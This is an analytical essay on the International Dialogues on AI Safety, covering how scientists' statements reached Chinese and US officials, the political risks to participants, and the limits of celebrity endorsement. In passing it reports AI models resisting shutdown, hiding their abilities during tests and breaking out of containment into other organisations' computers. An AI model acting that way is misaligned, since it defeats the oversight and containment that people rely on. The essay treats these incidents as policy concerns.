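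Bengio kept his main job at the Université de Montréal when Hinton and LeCun went to work for technology companies. Russell is a tenured professor at Berkeley. Tenure means that a university cannot dismiss a professor for unpopular opinions, and trying to dismiss a prizewinner would embarrass the university. Hinton is an emeritus professor and has no career left to damage. In July 2025 he spoke at a Shanghai conference that Premier Li Qiang had opened by announcing a Chinese-led body for international AI cooperation (Taipei Times, 2025). A junior American researcher with a defence grant would have faced many more questions about appearing on the same programme as China's premier.

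Eminence gives scientists little protection against a government. An agency can refuse a grant, a border officer can search a laptop, and a congressional committee can demand a university's records. Hinton and Bengio live in Canada, largely out of Congress's reach, but Russell works at Berkeley, a public university that depends on federal research money. In July 2023, two House committee chairs wrote to Berkeley about an institute it ran in Shenzhen with Tsinghua, the employer of both Yao and Zhang, because they suspected the institute was helping China acquire sensitive technology. Berkeley replied that its researchers there worked only on research meant for open publication, but it later gave up its share in the institute. The committees were interested in the institute, not in Russell's dialogues, but the fame of Berkeley and its professors did not deter them.

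### What politicians have criticised

Politicians have attacked inviting Chinese participants even to talks on AI safety. Shortly before the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the former British prime minister Liz Truss urged her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security. Sunak had already defended the invitation in a speech, saying there could be no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers, and a Chinese delegation attended the summit.

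Truss objected to one government inviting another, which is a bigger political act than a professor inviting a colleague. The organisers' accounts of IDAIS, and the newspaper articles on its Beijing and Venice statements, mention no politician attacking a participant for going. This could mean that eminent scientists provided good cover, or equally that few politicians had heard of the meetings, since critics seldom bother with a dialogue that has little effect.

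Truss doubted China's intentions rather than anyone's science, so a laureate would not be the best person to answer a critic like her. Guest and colleagues suggest inviting participants with varied opinions of the other countries, so that critics cannot dismiss the whole group as too friendly towards them. A former defence official known for distrusting Beijing might do more to reassure a hawkish senator than Turing laureates could.

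### The prosecution of Gang Chen

Gang Chen's case shows that scientific distinction can offer little protection from prosecution. Chen, a mechanical engineer born in China, is an American citizen and a professor at MIT who studies how heat moves through very small structures. He had led his department and belonged to the National Academy of Engineering. Federal agents arrested him on 14 January 2021. Prosecutors accused him of hiding links with Chinese institutions when he applied for a Department of Energy grant, and of failing to declare a Chinese bank account.

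The case was part of the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that began under the first Trump administration. According to The Wire China, it ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. MIT paid for Chen's defence, and its president explained that prosecutors had presented MIT's own agreement with a university in Shenzhen as Chen's. More than a hundred colleagues signed a letter of support. On 20 January 2022, prosecutors dropped all the charges, and the US attorney in Boston said her office could no longer meet its burden of proof. The Justice Department ended the initiative the following month.

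Chen's standing probably helped him after the arrest. Anming Hu, a less prominent engineer at the University of Tennessee, lost his job after prosecutors charged him in a similar case, and the university offered it back only after a judge acquitted him in 2021. Chen still spent a year under indictment, and he later said he was reluctant to apply for federal research money.

Both cases concerned research funding and paperwork rather than safety dialogues, but American participants of Chinese origin will remember them. Hinton, Bengio and Russell have no Chinese family ties that an investigator might treat as suspicious. A Chinese-born assistant professor may reasonably doubt that their presence at a meeting would make investigators less interested in her attendance.

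### The 2026 dispute over NeurIPS

Another test came in March 2026 from an ordinary scientific meeting, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). It is the field's most prominent annual gathering, where Hinton and two students presented the 2012 paper that persuaded many researchers to adopt deep learning. On 23 March its organisers published a handbook for the December meeting that linked to a broad American government database of sanctioned organisations. Authors from those organisations could not submit papers. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* named the telecommunications company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among those barred.

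The China Computer Federation urged researchers to boycott NeurIPS unless it changed the rule, and some senior researchers resigned, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, a Party-led federation of scientific societies, said it would no longer fund trips to the conference. Baptista reported for Reuters that the organisers reversed the rule soon afterwards, on the same day.

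NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. The database covered far more restrictions than the law required the conference to follow. The organisers said they "deeply apologize" for the alarm and had never meant to go beyond their legal obligations. The conference would refuse submissions only from organisations on a narrower Treasury list, often used against drug traffickers and militants.

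The dispute continued in China after the apology. In April, the Association for Science and Technology still refused to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 as achievements when it assessed scientists. A Chinese researcher who had been an area chair for the conference told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit papers because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers.

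A famous colleague could have done little for these researchers. The first rule applied to employers, so a laureate's attendance would not have exempted an engineer at Huawei. The Chinese response then put most of the pressure on people early in their careers, who, unlike academicians, still need conference papers to be promoted. Ren, who was the conference's communications chair in 2025, said that people and even organisations were "at the mercy of international politics and governments".

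Some Chinese scientists kept their ties with NeurIPS. On 2 December, a few days before the meeting opened, 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) celebrated Liu Tieyan as the first invited speaker from a university or research institute in China. If the Association for Science and Technology has kept to the position it took in April, a doctoral student who presented a paper at the same conference would get no credit for it in the association's assessments.

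## How far the statements reach into government

A policy may resemble a scientists' statement that no official ever read, because scientists and officials follow the same news and hear from the same companies. Crediting an IDAIS statement with influence would require knowing who in government received it and whether a later policy contains something distinctive from it, and considering what else could have led officials to the same idea.

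A policy is better evidence of a statement's influence when the two share a specific proposal, because nearly every AI policy matches a general request that AI be safe. A law making AI companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety would be much harder to explain without the Oxford statement. The Pugwash proposal for sealed seismic stations meets this standard fairly well, because it described a specific device and Khrushchev took it up within three months.

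### Briefings of Chinese officials

The clearest reports of officials receiving a statement come from China. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the March 2024 briefing in Beijing focused on the need for international cooperation. Meaghan Tobin of the New York Times mentioned the briefing six months later, probably relying on participants' accounts. *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the organisers' page on the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, describes a similar session where the scientists argued for a globally coordinated response to deceptive AI.

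None of these accounts names an official or a ministry, so it is hard to trace the text any further. According to Singer and colleagues, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the science ministry and the industry ministry have all shaped the country's AI rules, and the state planning commission has recently taken a larger role. A diplomat could have sincerely praised the red lines without having the power to impose them on Chinese developers.

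The statements may have reached the government mainly through participants' regular work rather than the briefings. Tobin noted that some participants came from state-funded institutes that advise the government, and Xue Lan advises the State Council. These people could have raised the statements at work without any foreigners present. Officials might still have learned from a joint session that well-known Western scientists would accept the same limits for their own countries.

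Zhang Ya-Qin has made the strongest claim about the statements' influence on governments. In September 2024, FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* quoted him as saying that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as "a critical and credible source of references" for policies and regulations. Zhang knows Chinese officials and may have heard this from them. But he co-founded the dialogue series, was speaking in its publicity, and named no policy.

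If he had a Chinese policy in mind, the most likely candidate is a decision that Communist Party leaders took in July 2024, four months after the Beijing briefing, at a meeting known as the Third Plenum. It set the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". Singer and colleagues call it the Party's most prominent endorsement of AI safety up to then. However, the decision did not specify which risks to address, and the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. None of the five red lines appears in Singer and colleagues' account of the decision. A senior official in Jiangsu province came closer to them in a follow-up article in People's Daily that called for research on "frontier safety technology".

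### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The best-documented trace is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which made its public debut in February 2025 at a side event of an international AI summit in Paris. Its supporters describe it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced in November 2023. Drawing on dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues attribute it to a group of "policy entrepreneurs", well-connected experts who had spent years pushing for official attention to severe AI risks. They profile Yao, Xue, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi as the notable figures, all of whom had taken part in IDAIS.

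Singer and colleagues were close to the people they studied. Singer's co-author Oliver Guest wrote the 2023 guide for organisers with Fynn Heide, who now runs the Safe AI Forum. Even so, they do not give the dialogues the main credit. In their account, AI safety became a more legitimate subject in China because leading Chinese scientists joined a series of international efforts in 2023, including a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May, the Oxford statement in October and the Bletchley Park summit in November. The new British and American institutes then gave the group a model to copy.

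The idea of a Chinese institute surfaced publicly in June 2024 at the Beijing Academy of AI's annual conference, where several Chinese panellists spoke enthusiastically about it in response to Max Tegmark. After the Third Plenum, several groups appeared to be bidding for the role. New institutions sprang up in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute. In September 2024 Zeng showed a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" during a speech at the United Nations. The body that finally appeared in Paris was a coalition of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua, so the government did not have to choose among the competing groups.

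The launch document contains the closest match to the IDAIS statements. It cites "various consensuses formed within the scientific community" as evidence that countries want to cooperate. It asks scientists and governments to agree on red lines and to set "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Beijing statement was about red lines. Early warning thresholds were on the agenda in Venice, five months before the launch, according to International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024).

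The resemblance arises because many of the same people were behind both. Xue's institute and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the launch. These people were repeating ideas they already held, now with what Fu called government support, although Singer and colleagues could not establish exactly how the association relates to the government. The association's wording therefore shows that officials let these people speak for China abroad in such terms, but not that officials accept the terms as a limit on Chinese companies.

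Singer and colleagues also think that most of the government's support had a less flattering motive, the wish to be included in international talks. By February 2025, ten jurisdictions had launched safety institutes, and China needed a body of its own to join their discussions. The association's limited capacity in June 2025, when Singer and colleagues wrote, fits this explanation. It seemed to have no dedicated staff or budget and did not test models itself, whereas Britain had given its institute £50 million a year and more than a hundred staff. The association's website existed only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order.

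A Turing laureate helped this effort, and so did people with government ties. Xue had access to the State Council, and Fu, a former vice minister, became the association's public advocate. Although Fu and Bengio agreed in the statements, she openly disagreed with him in a South China Morning Post article on the launch. Bengio has warned about releasing powerful models for anyone to download, while Fu argued that openness makes problems easier to find. China has a commercial interest in this question because its companies are among the leading developers of such models.

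The dialogues may also have influenced companies. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu, signed the Beijing statement in March 2024. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies promised to set risk thresholds for their models. Kai-Fu Lee met the scientists in Beijing, and his company 01.AI joined the commitments around the time of the Paris summit, as did another developer, MiniMax. But executives who wanted a good reputation abroad may simply have been readier both to meet the scientists and to sign the commitments. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry later produced a domestic version, which Singer and colleagues treat as an idea that spread from Seoul. Seventeen companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

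### Loss of control in official Chinese texts

Chinese officials have spoken more and more explicitly about AI escaping human control. MIRI has collected many examples in a memo, and Singer and colleagues describe others. MIRI is a campaign group, so it has a reason to pick the most encouraging quotations, but the dates still show which texts came before the dialogues.

| Date | Speaker or text | What it contains on control | IDAIS meetings held by then |
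|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Science ministry's ethical norms | AI must always stay under human control | 0 |
| July 2023 | Ambassador Zhang Jun, UN Security Council | AI must not become "a runaway wild horse"; people need a stop button | 0 |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | A supervision system for AI safety | 2 |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Monitoring, risk warning and emergency response | 3 |
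| July 2026 | Xi Jinping, World AI Conference | Measures "to forestall loss of control" | 5 |
| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Self-improvement, disobedience and deception as risks | 5 |

The first two rows suggest that IDAIS did not introduce the subject. Zhang Jun called for a way to stop AI systems "at critical moments" three months before the Oxford meeting. Chinese advisers may have influenced this language too, since Xue chaired the body that published the 2021 norms, but if so, they did it without the dialogues.

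The Politburo's interest in warnings and emergency response resembles the Venice statement, which called for emergency preparedness agreements seven months earlier. But emergency response is an ordinary part of Chinese government. A national law on it has been in force since 2007, and the Third Plenum had already placed AI safety alongside pandemics and cybersecurity. Xi's 2026 speech repeats the Politburo's list almost item by item, so his drafters probably copied it.

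The Framework gives the most detail. The national standards committee TC260 wrote it, and the authorities released it on 14 September 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). In a passage quoted by MIRI, the drafters ask whether AI's "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better ones, could take the technology beyond what people can anticipate or control. They also list disobedience and deception among the risks that models pose. The red lines in Beijing also included systems that improve themselves or deceive their makers, and deception was the subject in Shanghai.

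The drafters had a more direct source, though. According to MIRI, they covered industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities during tests or broke out of the environments meant to contain them. Singer and colleagues point to similar findings that Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their own systems. Engineers on a standards committee could learn of these risks from the reports, without a laureate's help. The day after the release, a foreign ministry spokesman, asked about recent warnings from the American AI industry, called for safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control."

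Most distinctively, the signatories of the Beijing statement wanted to prohibit certain systems. The Framework, as ETV Bharat describes it, classifies risks and recommends safeguards. It shares several topics with the statement, but neither description of the Framework mentions a prohibition. The dialogues may have helped indirectly, by making severe risks a respectable subject among Chinese scientists whom the drafters know. Historians allow that Pugwash had a similar indirect influence, which is about as hard to prove.

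### Separate worlds in Washington

American signatories are further removed from government. In China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a runner-up in a 2026 essay contest, Yaqi Li argues that the people who take part in Track II talks and the people who brief congressional committees on AI are largely separate groups. Private charities concerned with AI safety fund the talks, while the think tanks that dominate AI policy in Washington rely on government contracts and donors close to the defence industry, and want to keep the United States ahead of China. Li gives the example of a glossary of AI terms from the dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua. There is no procedure for passing its definitions to the American agency that sets technical standards.

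Li does not say how many people belong to both groups, but some do, such as Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Li also writes that the researchers who take part in IDAIS "are the same individuals who advise their respective governments", which is hard to reconcile with the essay's main argument and is much truer of Xue than of Russell or Hinton.

The Trump administration would have been hostile to the statements however well they were delivered. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. That position ruled out the international bodies that the Venice and Shanghai signatories had asked for. On 14 September 2026, Trump called concerns about AI a "global warming scam" and blamed Democrats for promoting them, according to ETV Bharat.

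The rejection was not total, since Trump had agreed in May 2026 to talk to Beijing about AI. The London signatories, who met the month before, had made requests that suit this position better. They asked leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models for dangerous abilities and to share warnings with one another. They proposed no new international authority, so an American official could adopt much of their list without accepting global governance.

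Congress is easier to reach. According to I-AIIG, at Senator Bernie Sanders's meeting in April 2026 Xue proposed "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could develop safety technology together, recognise each other's standards and jointly monitor risks. All four speakers, Xue, Zeng, Tegmark and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, thought uncontrollable AI was plausible and compared the problem with nuclear arms control.

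The meeting shows that Chinese participants in the dialogues can speak to an American senator in person without a Turing laureate accompanying them. It is weaker evidence that they influence policy, since I-AIIG's account mentions no other member of Congress and no bill. Sanders is an independent who caucuses with the Democratic minority, and Republicans who share Trump's view that the left is promoting the warnings would probably consider him a poor messenger.

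Hinton, who has signed IDAIS statements, briefed members of Congress in September 2026. But his Nobel Prize and his years at Google would have given them reason enough to listen, and he had been giving similar warnings since before the first dialogue. Other public comments that month could also have worried legislators. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, warned that AI might kill humanity by the end of the decade, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that progress "should be slower".

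### Former negotiators and Track II participants

Before Xi's September 2026 visit to Washington, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, ran a poll for the newsletter ChinaTalk comparing the views of former officials and Track II participants. He asked seven former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track II talks on AI safety. Each person rated twelve possible topics for an official AI dialogue from 1 to 5 on feasibility and on value. Feasibility was the chance that talks between the governments could make meaningful progress on the topic, and value was the topic's importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

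Both groups thought cooperation valuable. They disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II participants were more optimistic about nearly every topic, and they also saw the topics as more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics came out ahead:

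- AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Thirteen people are too few for a precise estimate, and Kimmel found the officials through his own contacts and the Track II participants through contacts and referrals. He does not report how many of the participants, if any, were eminent scientists. The gap between the two groups is still plausible. People who believe that talks are hopeless seldom join a Track II dialogue. Former officials remember China suspending talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, and nobody in Beijing answering the military hotline during the 2023 balloon incident.

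The poll does not show which group is right. But if the officials' doubts are typical, a statement can fail in Washington even when its readers accept all its claims about AI, because they may still expect China to stall, or to sign and then not comply. Bengio and Hinton can speak with authority about the risk, but they have no special knowledge of whether Beijing would keep an agreement. Kimmel advises the AI safety community to adapt its messages to "policymakers weathered by years of fractious dialogue". He also wants the two presidents to affirm publicly that catastrophic AI risks require talks, because this would give the officials who do the work "top-cover", which a statement from scientists cannot provide.

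### Who could act on the advice

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes another obstacle, which would remain even if the officials were persuaded. Its core idea is the expertise-authority gap, a phrase Xiao also uses, but here the gap is inside each government. The agencies that know most about testing advanced models have little power, while those with power know little about the models. The paper still treats distrust and rivalry as fundamental, but says poor organisation helps explain why leaders' promises may produce little even when they mean them.

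The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, has more expertise in evaluating frontier models than any other part of the US government, but it depends on voluntary agreements with the companies and cannot block a release. In April 2026, the White House pushed out CAISI's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. The Treasury has the president's confidence and leads the talks with Beijing, but it has a small staff for the job and has not traditionally had a major role in AI. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has run classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024, though only for nuclear and radiological dangers.

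China's problem is similar, according to the Asia Society. Regulators, ministries, the security services, the army and technical networks such as CnAISDA all have a stake in AI, but Beijing has not clearly given any of them the power to evaluate the risks of frontier models. The Asia Society concludes that leaders' support without institutions that have the expertise and authority to do this "produces a channel, not a process". In the short-lived Geneva talks of 2024, for example, generalist diplomats and White House staff ran the American side without technical capacity or authority over models, and the channel did not survive the change of president.

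A good proposal from a dialogue of scientists may have no obvious government office to receive it. The London signatories, for example, asked for agreed levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and delay a release. CAISI could help define the levels but could not order a delay. The Commerce Department has already restricted one model, using export control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. But that order responded to one model's weaknesses and involved no threshold agreed with China. Someone would have to bring these offices together, and the London statement does not name any of them.

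### The London statement and Bessent's aim for the talks

In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said an aim of the official talks was to halt the "proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The signatories of the London statement had given a similar warning about non-state actors, so an organiser might be tempted to claim this as a success.

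The dates suggest that the London statement could have influenced Bessent's remarks. The scientists met on 17–19 April, and Bessent spoke around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May. Tsinghua AIR did not post the full text until 27 May, and Tsinghua IIIS published its summary on 3 June. But the organisers had released each earlier statement within two weeks of its meeting. If they did the same this time, the London text was public by early May.

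No known contact connects the text to the Treasury, and the scientists are not known to have briefed any officials in London. Sanders's meeting took place between the London dialogue and Bessent's remark, but he has no role in the Treasury's talks. The speakers at the meeting also focused on AI systems escaping control rather than on terrorists or criminals using them.

The two positions also have less in common than the shared phrase "non-state actors" suggests, because the phrase is standard in arms control. The UN Security Council used it in a 2004 resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. In the quoted remarks, Bessent mentions none of the London measures, such as early access for network defenders or compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. His word "proliferation" may also reflect a separate American complaint. Kimmel lists the spread of open-weight models,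 which anyone can download and run, among the grievances of Beijing's critics in Washington. An American official could therefore want to stop powerful models from spreading in order to restrain Chinese companies as well as terrorists.

The signatories and Bessent were probably reacting to the same developments. According to the London text, frontier systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. On 13 May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected think tank in Beijing, cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of how quickly such dangers were growing. Xiao had written the day before about attack capabilities reaching non-state actors. She is not an entirely independent source, since Fu Ying leads the Tsinghua centre where she works, but Chinese policy experts were discussing the threat in the week of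 the summit. The Treasury also had its own reasons for concern, because hackers could attack banks and American security agencies could give Bessent far more detail about the danger than a public statement.

The London statement is therefore probably not why Bessent chose this aim. A Treasury paper that cited it, or an official who recalled receiving it, would be good reason to reconsider. A policy that followed one of the statement's unusual requests would be stronger evidence of influence than a shared phrase. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 came close. It created a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities and encouraged developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director played a major role in drafting it, according to the Asia Society, and the National Security Agency and the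 federal cybersecurity agency also took part. But the order left participation voluntary, and the London signatories had asked governments not to rely on voluntary commitments alone.

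## When a statement reads as celebrity endorsement

In the London statement, the signatories write that AI systems outperform experts with doctorates on tasks relevant to designing pathogens, and that controlled studies found such systems helpful in virology. They name no study, and the only footnote in the English text defines "non-state actors". An official deciding whether to believe these claims has little to go on except the signatures. Tsinghua AIR published the text under a headline that attributes it to Bengio, Yao and Zhang. Bengio is a neural-network researcher, Yao is a theorist of computation and Zhang is an engineer, and none of them is a biologist.

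A reader who accepts a statement because of who signed it learns that the signatories believe it, but not why it is true. Trusting them would be reasonable if they were experts on everything in the text, much as a patient can trust a surgeon about surgery. But the dialogue statements mix claims about AI models with forecasts and claims about biology, trade and law, and a Turing Award is evidence of expertise in only some of these areas. A sceptic who notices this may also discount the claims that the laureates do understand.

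### The letters that surround the statements

Officials and journalists see the dialogue statements alongside a run of open letters, many signed by the same people. The best known is the *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The 22-word statement says that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The centre says it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously, so the list of signatories was most of the message.

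The centre sorted the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The second group includes Bill Gates, the musician Grimes and an Apollo astronaut, but also Martin Hellman, who won a Turing Award for cryptography, and Joseph Sifakis, who won one for methods of checking software. Evidently the centre did not think the prize alone makes someone an AI scientist. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed.

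Politicians warmly received the sentence, which contained no request for them to refuse. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said his government was looking at it very carefully. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety and the think tank The Future Society led the campaign, with help from Russell's centre at Berkeley. They launched it in September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* counted more than 200 names at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, and remarked that the actor Stephen Fry was there "slightly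 incongruously". The campaign now claims more than 300.

All four founders of IDAIS signed the call, as did Hinton, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Unlike the first four dialogue statements, it also had signatories from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The chief executives who had signed the one-sentence 2023 statement did not sign this one. The campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to later "scientific-diplomatic dialogues", which probably made the call easier to sign.

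Washington was unreceptive. Transformer pointed to the AI Action Plan, in which the administration had complained two months earlier that international efforts too often promoted "burdensome regulations". In the week of the launch, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected global governance of AI. By late November 2026, five weeks before the deadline, the closest Trump and Xi had come to agreeing on a red line was that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

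A month after the red-lines call, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and strong public support. According to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025), the signatories included Hinton and four other Nobel laureates, Bengio, half a dozen former members of Congress, Prince Harry and his wife, and the businessman Richard Branson. The headline misstates the request, because AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system about as capable as a person, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Someone who read only the headline would misunderstand what the signatories wanted.

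The institute had also polled 2,000 American adults, 64 per cent of whom wanted developers to stop work on superhuman AI, either permanently or until it was proved safe. The poll is better evidence of public support than the famous signatures. The statement still had little effect on policy. In September 2026 the White House reached an accord with six AI companies that committed them only to voluntary safety measures, with no formal enforcement.

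The latest letter came from academics and has the fewest celebrities. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*, released on 13 October 2026, responded to a series of incidents in which AI models broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. The signatories asked developers to disconnect hacking-capable models from the internet by default. They also wanted an international body to set standards for containing models. Every failure would have to be reported to that body, which would eventually publish the reports. David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the Canadian news site BetaKit that he and his colleagues drafted the letter after talking to people in both AI and security.

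These signatories know the subject. Dan Boneh of Stanford is a leading cryptographer, and others work at computer security institutes. Yet BetaKit's headline and most of the coverage named Hinton and Bengio, who are not security specialists. After the release, the list grew from 420 names to 463 in dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* and 499 in a 19 October report by InfoCom, a Greek technology site.

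It is hard to find an official response that the letter caused. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* notes that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts in September. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had said on 9 October that existing EU law was enough to deal with rogue AI. Some signatories may have more influence from inside government than through the letter. Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis lead the research programme of Canada's AI safety institute, and Gillian Hadfield had just joined the Canadian prime minister's AI advisory council.

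### When the laureates disagree

Yann LeCun did not sign the October letter. He thinks the break-ins were mainly engineering failures, not a sign that AI threatens humanity's existence. He and Bengio took opposite sides on whether AI poses such a threat in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023. LeCun argues, roughly, that today's language models do not understand the physical world and cannot plan well, that being intelligent does not make a system want to dominate anyone, and that engineers will build in safeguards as machines become more capable. Hinton and Bengio expect systems to become more capable than people sooner than LeCun does, and think nobody yet knows how to give them goals that would reliably keep them under control.

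Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award for the same body of work, so a layperson cannot use the prize to decide between them. Siding with the majority hardly helps. Suppose each laureate has a 60 per cent chance of being right about the danger, independently of the others. When two disagree with the third, the odds that the two are right are 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 60 to 40, the same as after asking one laureate. The assumption of independence is also generous, because LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher and later alongside Bengio at Bell Labs. If a prize for training neural networks doesn't indicate skill at predicting what society will do with them, each laureate's chance is closer to 50 per cent and the majority view is almost no evidence.

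The winners of the next prize for AI were also divided. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Barto had signed the sentence about extinction, but Sutton thinks the fear is misplaced and has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them.

The scientists' interests don't settle the disagreement either. LeCun spent more than a decade at Meta, which would have had to comply with any new rules, so there is reason to discount his view a little. Hinton left Google before he began his warnings, but he has since become famous for them. It makes more sense to ask what each scientist knows that the others don't, and on the disputed points that seems to be very little.

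A survey is a better guide to what the field thinks than any list of signatures, because the researcher decides whom to ask. In autumn 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. Most of the people invited did not reply, and the survey is three years old. Still, it suggests that none of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun is an outlier. It also shows how hard it would be to tell when the "broad scientific consensus" required by the superintelligence statement had been reached.

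An official can adopt some of the requests without deciding which laureate is right about extinction, but a ban on superintelligence is not one of them. The October letter acknowledged that one could see the incidents as a failure to make models behave predictably or as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". The latter is more or less LeCun's diagnosis. Disconnecting dangerous models from the internet makes sense on either reading.

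### When endorsement lowers trust

A famous name can persuade readers too easily, but it can also put them off. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Floyd Jiuyun Zhang, then at Stanford, tested the effect in an experiment with 4,260 Americans, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2023. He randomly assigned them to read about either the endorsement or the journal's new visual design. He then asked how much they trusted *Nature* and scientists in general, and offered them articles about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked.

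Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less than those who had read about the design, and asked for its vaccine articles less often. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly, if at all, and the endorsement showed little sign of changing anyone's opinion of either candidate.

The comparison with AI is loose. IDAIS signatories support no candidate, and many are foreigners who can't vote in America. Zhang's subjects were ordinary citizens, not officials, and he measured their reactions immediately, when an effect is likely to be largest. But his result depends on readers seeing the scientists as taking a political side, and in September 2026 Trump blamed Democrats for promoting concern about AI. A Republican staffer who shares that view might react to Hinton's signature as Trump supporters reacted to *Nature*'s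 editorial, and might be more suspicious of the next technical warning from the same people.

Experiments on climate change are more encouraging. Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024) told people in 27 countries that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Participants then estimated the consensus more accurately and believed slightly more strongly in climate change, but they did not become more willing to support public action. No comparable figure exists for AI, and a letter from 500 people who were willing to sign does not provide one. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, nonetheless described the red-lines call as "a very strong consensus", according to Communications of the ACM.

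### What negotiation adds

Defenders of the dialogues can fairly reply that the statements differ from open letters. Participants argue over the wording for days with people who answer to a rival government, and each side can refuse a sentence it dislikes.

The London text shows signs of such bargaining. The signatories ask for tests before release and for delays where a model is dangerous, particularly for "frontier open-weight releases", because nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded. Bengio already held that position. Fortune (2026) reported on the day the meeting opened that he thought open models with hacking skills might be more dangerous than Anthropic's closed Mythos, since users can strip out the safeguards. Yao and Zhang signed too, although Fu Ying had publicly defended openness a year earlier. Because the limit would fall heavily on Chinese companies, a Chinese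 scientist's endorsement of it is more informative than an American's. The sentence on open-weight releases also says that delays are "not necessarily permanent", which looks like a concession made to reach agreement, though there is no public record of who asked for it.

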